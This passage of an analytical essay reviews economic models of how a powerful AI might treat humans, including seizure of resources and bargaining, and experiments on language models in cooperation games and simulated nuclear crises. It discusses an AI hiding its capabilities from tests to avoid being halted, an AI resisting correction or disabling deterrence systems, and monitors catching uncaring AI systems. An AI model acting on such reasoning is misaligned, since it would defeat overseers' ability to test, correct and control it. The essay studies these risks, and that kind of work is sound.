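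In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, and people can move some of their production to a rival's territory. The AI can take everything at once or take a moderate amount each period. Let S be what it gets in the period when it takes everything, s what it gets in each later period after people have fled, and T what it gets in every period if it takes only a moderate amount. (These letters have different meanings from those in the prisoner's dilemma.) The AI weighs one large gain against smaller lasting ones, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so with a discount factor of δ, restraint is at least as good for it when

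δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The left side is the discounted loss in the next period, and the right side is the extra amount the AI gets by taking everything now. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI's discount factor must be at least 60/90, or about 0.67:

| Discount factor | Value of taking 40 every period | Value of taking 100 now and 10 in each later period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 |
| 0.67 | 120 | 120 |
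| 0.9 | 400 | 190 |

In the third case, the AI has no rivals, so people can't flee. The condition stays the same, but now later takings fall because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more. The AI becomes one of Olson's stationary bandits, with a lasting stake in what its subjects produce. Thompson expects it to be patient, because software can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. Under this model, a powerful AI with no interest in the future takes everything, so he thinks it could be a mistake to train AI systems to care only about the short term, which some safety researchers have suggested as a way to make them seek less power.

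Even a long-lived AI may be impatient about zinc, because it may find another source and no longer need the supply from humans. If its discount factor is 0.95 and the chance each year that it will stop needing human zinc exceeds about 30 per cent, its effective discount factor falls below 0.67 and it does better by taking everything now.

In the last case, the AI has only one opportunity to take from humans. People protect themselves as Leeson's African villagers did, by producing only what they need to live on until the AI pays in advance for more. If trade is worth E to the AI and leaving people alone is worth I, the AI will pay in advance as long as its discount factor over the time it must wait is at least I/E. This threshold is one half when E is 60 and I is 30. A less patient AI leaves people alone, and they have only a bare living.

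Thompson describes each case as worse for humans than the one before, but his payoffs don't quite support this. In the second and third cases the AI never trades, because even the reduced amount it can take after a full seizure is worth more to it than trading at the market price. People keep part of what they produce and get nothing for the rest. In the last case, a patient enough AI pays them the full price. This better result depends on the AI being unable to force people to work, which is a strange limit to assume for an AI that no government can punish.

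In this model, the AI confiscates everything only if humans can neither punish it nor leave, and it is also impatient. These conditions are narrower than "powerful and misaligned", but people who avoid full confiscation can still end up in a terrible position. Thompson writes that the model also covers slavery. A patient AI would feed its slaves, treat their illnesses and educate them if that increased what it could take from them over time.

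Thompson uses comparative advantage to explain why the AI would want what humans make, so his argument depends on the same question about chips and energy. For an AI that supplies itself, he considers only harmful side effects, such as pollution, and suggests that people could bribe it to stop. They would be willing to pay more to prevent greater harm. But people can't easily bribe an AI that wants nothing from them.

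### Staying as well off as before

Mohseni models an AI whose need for humans fades and asks when people would remain at least as well off as they were before AI. Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources, all of which humans had before AI. The share humans need to stay as well off as before, x_h, depends on how much they can do with those resources. If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, humans need only a fifth of them, so x_h is 0.2.

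The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human help. An AI that relies completely on human workers and power stations has a θ of 0, and one that can run everything itself has a θ of 1. Suppose first that the AI cares nothing for humans. With their help it gets full use of whatever resources it keeps. Without them it has all the resources but is only θ times as productive. It therefore gains from cooperation only if humans get less than 1 − θ:

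| Independence (θ) | Humans must get less than | Humans must get more than | Can both gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.2 | No |

Trade can therefore keep humans above their old position only while θ is below 0.8, assuming that the share needed to keep people working is no larger than x_h. The AI's capability has no direct effect on this limit, because a more capable AI would do better both with humans and alone, in the same proportion. The protection depends instead on whether the AI could manage without people, so Mohseni recommends tracking how far AI depends on humans as well as what it can do.

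Even below the limit, humans may not get what they need. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it gives them only enough to keep them working or what they could get by refusing, whichever is more. Suppose a share of 0.05 keeps people working, and they would lose 80 per cent of their earlier welfare in a breakdown. They then end up with about a third of their earlier welfare, even if the AI depends on them completely.

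Competition between AIs protects humans only while their help is valuable. AIs that want human help will bid against each other until humans get the full value of that help, 1 − θ. As that value approaches zero, humans get almost nothing, however many AIs are bidding. Thompson's rivals would offer the same limited protection, since they compete for human output and would stop when they no longer wanted it.

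Humans can also gain leverage by being able to do damage. Mohseni uses γ for the AI's loss from that damage, measured as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources. The AI will accept any deal that gives humans a share below 1 − θ + γ. If θ is 0.9, the AI would concede less than 0.1 for human help alone. If humans could also do damage of 0.15, it would concede any share below 0.25, which is enough to cover the 0.2 they need. Once θ reaches 1, the AI would concede nothing for human help, so γ alone has to exceed 0.2.

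As in Fearon's model, the same damage deters less when there is more to gain. If humans can destroy 30 units of output, γ falls from 0.3 to 0.03 as the AI's output grows from 100 to 1,000. But γ doesn't have to fall, since whoever can switch off half of an AI's electricity may stop half of its work however much it produces. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans might set up an automatic system to destroy resources that an AI would want if it took over, like the system the Soviet Union built for its nuclear missiles. But an AI that doesn't need humans would be better off without them or the system, so it would have a reason to look for a safe way to disable both.

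### How much would the AI have to care?

The AI in Mohseni's model neither needs nor fears humans, so it leaves them what they need only if it cares about them. Mohseni represents this care by α, the weight the AI gives to human welfare, and the remaining weight, 1 − α, goes to the AI's own goal. Capability, κ, is how much of that goal the AI can achieve with one unit of resources.

Before AI, human welfare on Mohseni's scale was about 0.63. To restore it, the AI must give up 0.2 of the resources, and so 0.2κ of its own goal. Compared with leaving humans nothing, this is worthwhile only if

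0.63α > 0.2κ(1 − α)

That gives the minimum in the second column below. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it also has to value the last bit of the human share more than any other use for it, so it must care somewhat more:

| Capability (κ) | Minimum α under any bargain | α needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
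| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

Mohseni warns against reading much into any single figure, because α depends on the units chosen for human welfare and for the AI's goal. The important result is that a more capable AI gives up more by leaving resources to humans, so it has to care more about them before it will do so.

That trend depends on the premise that the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that as the AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from an extra unit of resources grows without limit compared with the value humans would get from that unit. An AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible fits this premise because it can always use another computer, but one that wants to keep one factory running well eventually has no use for more resources.

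Mohseni tested how much the premise matters by solving the model for 16,384 combinations of its other assumptions. In 294 of them, the AI was very independent, had strong bargaining power and could leave humans much worse off if bargaining failed. When the AI's goal grew in value with its capability, half of these cases required an α above 0.98. When it didn't, the median required α was 0.51, and no case required 0.9 or more.

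The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. It doesn't have to make them work or control them, and if its wants are limited, it can satisfy those wants without taking what people have. Mohseni agrees that such an AI would leave people no worse off than before. But an AI with open-ended goals could make people poorer without being hostile to them, just by outbidding them for land and energy.

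Yudkowsky thinks open-ended goals are likely because developers profit from systems that keep working on hard problems and will replace an easygoing AI with a more ambitious one. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to persist with a task, but weaker evidence that they will seek unlimited resources for themselves, since a system can work very hard at a task and stop when it has finished.

Economic growth might also keep the required care from rising. If resources became more productive in human hands as fast as the AI became more capable, people would need an ever smaller share of them, and the α in the last column of the table would stay at about 0.73. Mohseni doubts that this could continue indefinitely, because people need some land, food and energy whatever technology they have.

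People may value not only comfort but also being able to correct the AI. If so, even an AI with limited goals must care about them enough to accept correction. Suppose this control makes up half of their welfare, and the AI would otherwise achieve its goal in full. The AI then has more reason to resist oversight when oversight is more likely to lead to correction. If complete human control would mean a 10 per cent chance of correction, α must be at least 0.17, and if it would mean a 50 per cent chance, α must be at least 0.5.

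### The change from dependence to independence

Humans might try to stop AI development while AI still needs them. Mohseni models this as a choice between keeping the present bargain permanently and developing a more capable, more independent AI. Humans stop if they expect a worse bargain later, even when continuing could have made both sides better off. The cause is the same as in a preventive war, since the rising side, here the AI, can't credibly promise to share its later gains. Any device for binding the AI to a promise would have to work on a later system that may be able to outthink the people who built it. Mohseni therefore recommends building such devices while humans can still stop development.

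A moderately caring AI can make this problem worse. In one set of examples, humans stopped when both sides could have gained from continuing. This happened in 65 per cent of cases when the AI didn't care about them at all, and in 86 per cent when α, which measures how much it cared, was 0.8. The more caring AI already treated people so well that they had more to lose by continuing. When α was at least 0.998, they always continued.

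Humans also need to know when to halt an AI. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, every capable AI that wants to keep running has a reason to look weaker than it is, even one that means well. Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the AI, and tests have a 60 per cent chance of catching it if it hides its abilities. Hiding them gives it a 40 per cent chance of continuing, which is worth 4 on average, so it will hide them if the drawbacks of doing so amount to less than 4. Tests then give humans the least information when they need it most, and an AI that hides its abilities isn't necessarily misaligned. Developers can already make language models deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Mohseni concludes that the decision to halt an AI should not depend on capability alone.

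Another problem is that there will be many AI systems, and some will spread faster than others. Suppose they grow in proportion to the resources they keep. A caring system leaves humans 20 per cent of its resources, while an uncaring one keeps everything unless monitors catch it and take half. Monitors must then catch more than 40 per cent of uncaring systems, or the uncaring ones will take over. A more generous system is harder to protect. If it left humans 40 per cent, monitors would have to catch more than 80 per cent of uncaring systems.

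When AI systems monitor each other, the outcome can depend on how many of them are uncaring at the start. Suppose a population of entirely caring systems would catch 80 per cent of uncaring ones, and the detection rate falls as uncaring systems replace caring monitors. Uncaring systems then die out if they start as less than half of the population and take over if they start as more than half. If an entirely caring population would catch only 50 per cent, the tipping point would fall to one fifth. Mohseni therefore wants monitors to come from outside the population they watch.

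One very caring AI would not solve the problem. It could not grow using the resources it gave to humans, so its share of the world's resources would shrink while less caring systems expanded. For now, though, people decide which AI systems to copy and which to retire. Mohseni counts this as a kind of penalty, and it makes the process more like dog breeding than natural selection. The result is therefore most worrying for a future in which AI systems obtain their own resources and copy themselves.

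Finally, some people may keep their leverage much longer than others. An AI needn't pay much for anything that competing suppliers sell, but a group that controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, can charge more. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of the population controls such a resource. Even if the AI doesn't care about this group at all, the group stays better off than before until θ exceeds 0.92. The other 95 per cent need an α of 0.81 when θ is only 0.5.

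That gap comes from assuming that most people have less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. If they had the small group's advantages, they would not need the AI to care about them at that point either. Still, the assumption is plausible, and it applies to proposals to control AI through the supply of chips. Such control can protect the people who hold it, but everyone else would depend on how those people treated them.

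### Where the two models disagree

Thompson and Mohseni reach conclusions that sound opposite partly because Thompson asks whether the AI would take everything, while Mohseni asks whether humans would be better off than before AI. If an AI kept people working but left them with a third of their former welfare, Thompson would be right to say that they had avoided catastrophe, and Mohseni would be right to say that the relationship no longer benefited them.

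They also differ about whether the AI will keep needing people. In Thompson's model, taking everything now reduces what the AI can take later, because people flee or stop producing. This is true of zinc that people have yet to mine. It isn't true of the land they live on, which would be just as useful to the AI after they had gone. Suppose the AI could get 100 a year from that land by taking all of it, or 40 by taking part. Now s is as large as S, so Thompson's condition becomes

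δ × 0 ≥ 60

No amount of patience can satisfy this condition. A patient AI would have more to gain from taking the land, because it would place more value on future years of use. Thompson's argument is therefore strongest for an AI that wants what people produce, and it gives no reason to expect restraint from one that wants only the resources they use.

Mohseni's conclusion also leaves open how far people would fall below their old position. They could be slightly poorer or dead, depending on what the model assumes they would lose if bargaining failed. If they would lose only 10 per cent, even an AI with all the bargaining power would leave them with 90 per cent of what they had before. Mohseni also assumes that humans will lose their leverage. This is reasonable if AI and robots can take over the whole supply chain for computing, but Mohseni allows that new tasks for people might keep appearing.

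### Law among AI systems

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2009 that people could live off their property, like pensioners, as long as they and the machines accepted the same law. Mohseni replies that once humans have no leverage, somebody else must enforce that law. If another AI enforces it, that AI's attitude to humans becomes the important question. Building the restraint into the AI itself would be a form of alignment.

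However, an enforcer might protect humans without caring about them if AI systems needed secure property among themselves, just as a lord might spare a peasant's field to keep his own land safe. This restraint is stronger when no single system can take much. Suppose each system would lose 50 if order among them broke down. A system that could gain 20 by seizing everything people own would hold back only if the seizure raised the chance of a breakdown by more than 40 percentage points. If ten systems could each seize only a tenth, each would gain 2 and would hold back if its seizure raised that chance by more than 4 points.

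The danger is that the ten might agree on how to divide human property, much as European governments agreed on rules for claiming the African coast. They would find it harder to agree if taking from humans also meant taking from one another, for example because people and AI systems owned shares in the same companies.

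## How do people and today's AI systems treat each other in experiments?

Thompson and Mohseni had to assume how a future AI would weigh its own gains against ours. Nobody can test that yet, but researchers can have people and today's AI systems play the standard games, usually for points or small sums of money. How people behave matters too, because an AI has little reason to rely on the promises of people who cheat it whenever they can.

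### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reported nine online experiments in which participants played with either another person or an AI agent. In the main experiments, the agent cooperated as often as people had in the same position. In the trust game, the first player could settle for 30 points each or trust the second player, who could then share (70 each) or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Of the second players, 79 per cent expected a human partner to trust them and 83 per cent expected an AI partner to. But 75 per cent shared with a human, and only 34 per cent shared with an AI.

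Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 people from the earlier American experiments. The percentages who cooperated were:

| Game | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74 | 78 | 68 | 79 |
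| Trust, second player | 75 | 34 | 66 | 56 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49 | 36 | 41 | 42 |
| Chicken (both get nothing if neither gives way) | 69 | 56 | – | – |
| Stag hunt | 86 | 80 | – | – |

The Americans treated the AI clearly worse only where they could gain by it. In the stag hunt, a player who lets down a cooperative partner finishes ahead of that partner but earns 50 points instead of 100. The gap between AI and human partners in that game was 6 percentage points, which could be chance. So people were after the money and didn't especially want to beat the AI. In another game, the partner could take a risk purely to be kind. Of the 51 people whose AI partner took that risk, 40 then kept everything for themselves, and those who exploited a kind partner felt less guilty if it was an AI.

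Each participant played only once, so, as in the earlier trust games, goodwill or fairness must have kept most second players honest with another person. Many of them didn't treat a machine the same way, which is understandable when the machine can't spend its points. In follow-up experiments, half the participants learned that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented, but people still exploited it in the trust game. The effect in chicken was weaker.

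In Japan, the odds that a second player would share were 0.65 times as high with an AI as with a human, and in the United States they were 0.17 times as high. The Japanese difference could be due to chance. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for Americans. Karpus and colleagues describe exploitation of AI as absent in Japan, which the study cannot establish because, by their own calculation, it had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a difference as small as the one they observed. There is better evidence that exploitation of AI is weaker in Japan than in the United States, though it comes mainly from the trust game.

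Later experiments have given mixed results. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) cites work by Dvorak and colleagues, who found that people were less trusting, fair and cooperative in several two-player games when they knew the other player was GPT. But *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that labelling a group member as an AI made no detectable difference to how much people cooperated. Participants saw only the group's combined behavior, so they could hardly single out the AI for worse treatment.

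### Playing with an AI more than once

People have more reason to treat an AI well if it can retaliate. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0, and each game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after every round. With these payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation if the chance of continuing is at least 35 per cent.

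Without chat, people cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds. A single chat before the game raised this to 84 per cent, and chatting before every round raised it to 85. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round in at least about 90 per cent of games, whether or not the players could chat, so chat mainly changed the humans' behaviour. When cooperation broke down, the human had defected first in 99.6 per cent of cases without chat and in 82 to 95 per cent with it.

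GPT-5.2 mostly played tit for tat, copying its partner's last move. Someone who always cooperates against that strategy can expect 150 points a game, compared with 105 for someone who always defects. Yet Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40 per cent of the people who couldn't chat with the AI planned to defect every time. They were losing money, which suggests that they didn't trust the AI or hadn't understood that it would retaliate. Letting people chat with it almost completely solved this problem, as one would expect if the game is really a stag hunt.

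Anwar and Georgalos found that people who could chat before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another human. In 2019, by contrast, Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that cooperation with a machine fell sharply once people knew they were dealing with a machine. Chatting may explain the difference, but Anwar and Georgalos didn't include pairs of humans who couldn't chat, so their experiment can't show whether chat overcame a prejudice against machines. People also had 120 seconds to chat with the AI and only 40 with a human, partly to allow for the AI's slower replies.

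The players kept their promises to cooperate, including conditional ones, in 94 to 98 per cent of cases. But when a partner defected, they carried out their threats to punish only half the time.

### How language models play repeated games

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025), Elif Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 and other language models play against each other, simple fixed strategies and people. GPT-4 did well in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where looking after its own interests helped it, but if its partner defected once, it defected for the rest of the game. It did worse in coordination games, including one where two players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one, so the fair solution is to take turns. GPT-4 kept choosing the option it preferred, though it did better when the researchers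 first asked it to predict the other player's move.

Newer models vary widely in how much they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models were about as good as each other at coordination and at thinking several steps ahead, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in one-off prisoner's dilemmas.

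The last round of a ten-round game shows what happens when retaliation is no longer possible:

| Player | Cooperates in round 1 | Cooperates in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | below 3% | below 3% |

People typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time when they know a round is the last. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and then always defected in the last round, much as Hardin's Trifonov was honest only as long as he expected another loan. Claude went on cooperating in the last round, which fear of retaliation can't explain. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for itself, but accepts that Claude may simply not apply last-round reasoning to these games.

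Models also differ in how they respond to the likely length of a game. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros varied the chance that a game would end after each round. When that chance rose from 10 to 25 per cent, Gemini's probability of cooperating again after a partner had cheated it fell from 3.4 to 1.7 per cent. At 75 per cent, Gemini always defected, as the formula for the repeated prisoner's dilemma predicts for the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. OpenAI's models at first did the opposite, becoming more forgiving between 10 and 25 per cent.

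How a language model treats a partner can depend on how the partner is described as well as on how the partner has behaved. *Social Priors* (2026) compared "prosocial" and "antisocial" versions of language models in a trust game where each could send up to $10. After ten exchanges in which the partner had returned money fairly, the antisocial models sent $7.30 to an unspecified person but only $3.70 to someone described as a user of an AI assistant. The prosocial models sent about $8.60 to both.

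Models may also favour partners that resemble them. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate. But *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists a 2024 experiment in which language models acting as sellers cooperated at their customers' expense by keeping prices above the competitive level.

### Giving one model power over others

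In most of these games the two sides have the same options. Borah (2026) gave one player more power in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*. Four copies of the same model shared a pool of 120 points for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they left doubled before the next round, up to a limit of 120, but the pool collapsed if they left less than 12. Each player earned a third of what it took plus a quarter of what remained. In some games one player, the boss, could move last after seeing what the others took. In others that player was a king, who could also take everything that was left.

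The table shows how many of five runs lasted all 12 rounds:

| Model | All equal | With a boss | With a king | With a king who could lie about the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These kings acted like roving bandits, taking nearly everything at once in a game that rewarded restraint. Suppose the pool is full and the other three players take 15 each, leaving 75. A king who takes all 75 earns 25 points and ends the game. A king who takes 15 earns 20 points, and the pool refills. Taking 15 is therefore the better plan for any king that values the next round at least a fifth as much as this one, and over 12 rounds it earns 240 points. As king, GPT-4o mini took 96 per cent of what was left, and all four players together averaged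 42 points. When they played as equals, they had averaged 1,032 together, or 258 each, so the king also earned far less than an equal player had.

This doesn't look like a strong party exploiting the weak out of calculated self-interest, because Olson's selfish but patient ruler would have done much better. But even a sensible king would have looked after the pool rather than the other players, who supplied nothing it needed and couldn't punish it. The experiment tests whether a model can recognize its own long-term interest, and with only five runs per game, the evidence is limited.

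Models can also handle leverage badly when they bargain. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), researchers gave buyers and sellers strong or weak alternatives to a deal, and more or less time pressure. By Nash's reasoning, a party with a better alternative should get better terms. But sellers in a weak position still opened with extreme prices, and models often conceded more from a strong position than from a weak one. OpenAI's o4-mini made its largest concessions as a buyer in a scenario where it held the advantage.

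Bargaining skill may matter more than starting position when models negotiate with each other. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that stronger models took more from weaker ones in games where either side could have held out. When Gemini 2.5 Pro made the proposals in a bargaining game against GPT-4.1 mini, its average payoff was 83, noticeably higher than other models got as proposers. People who let a weaker model negotiate for them could lose out in the same way, even if the law gave both sides equal rights.

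### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on deterrence. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

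Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent back down. The other side de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 moves at the nuclear level, and after 18 per cent of the moves that used tactical nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a minimal one, however badly it was losing. The most conciliatory move any model made was to return to the starting position.

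The models never made a concession to reach a deal in Fearon's bargaining range. The game itself may be one reason. If neither side had scored a knockout, the side ahead at the end won, so conceding half the territory could look like losing. A nuclear war also did the models themselves no harm. The games started with a crisis already under way, so the figures don't show how often the fear of nuclear weapons would have prevented one.

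Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, in which its opponents learned to expect restraint and pushed harder. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight. In one of these, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack, which the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out war. The deadlines varied with the scenario, so they may not fully explain the difference. But the pattern resembles Gemini's defection in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, and it shows that past restraint may reveal little about what a player will do at the end.

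In every game about a shift of power, the models argued for acting before the balance changed, as a declining state does in textbook accounts of preventive war. But the scenario had told them that the opportunity might not come again. *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, King's College London's publicity for the study, goes slightly beyond the results when it reports that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios. Payne's figure is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, and such signals include alerts and posturing.

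### Strategy or training?

A person who wins 100 points in the trust game takes home real money, but a language model that wins them gets nothing. The choices it makes when playing for points may differ from those it would make to avoid being retrained or to get computing power it could use.

The instructions also affect the results. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) warns that a prompt calling defection a great strategy would probably produce heavily biased data. An accidental change can also reverse the meaning of a result. In the prisoner's dilemmas that *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) re-examined, models kept cooperating about 90% of the time through the 15th and final round. That would contradict the standard theory if they had known when the game would end. The audit found that the prompts left this out, so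 cooperating to the end could have been rational.

Models' training data also includes writing about these games. Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters, but a model can still recognise a prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs and repeat what textbooks recommend. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) notes research finding that a model's written reasoning is not a reliable guide to why it acted, so asking a model to explain its choice doesn't settle whether it was repeating textbook advice.

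A better clue is whether behaviour changes when the incentives do. Gemini cooperated less when the game was likely to end sooner, which looks like calculation, whether it worked out the answer or remembered it. Anwar and Georgalos describe an experiment in which two copies of the older GPT-3.5 cooperated at high rates almost regardless of how long the game was likely to last or how large the rewards for cooperating were. That looks more like a habit from training, and Claude's cooperation in the last round may be one too. Affonso found that who developed a model predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did.

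A partner that cooperates out of habit has one advantage for a weaker party over a partner that calculates, because it can keep cooperating after the threat of retaliation has gone. But an AI model's developer can change that habit. Among OpenAI's "mini" models, cooperation fell from 50 per cent in GPT-4o mini to 39 per cent in GPT-4.1 mini and 6 per cent in GPT-5 mini, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8 to 57 per cent over several generations. Learning to trust one of these models would therefore have given someone little reason to trust its successor.
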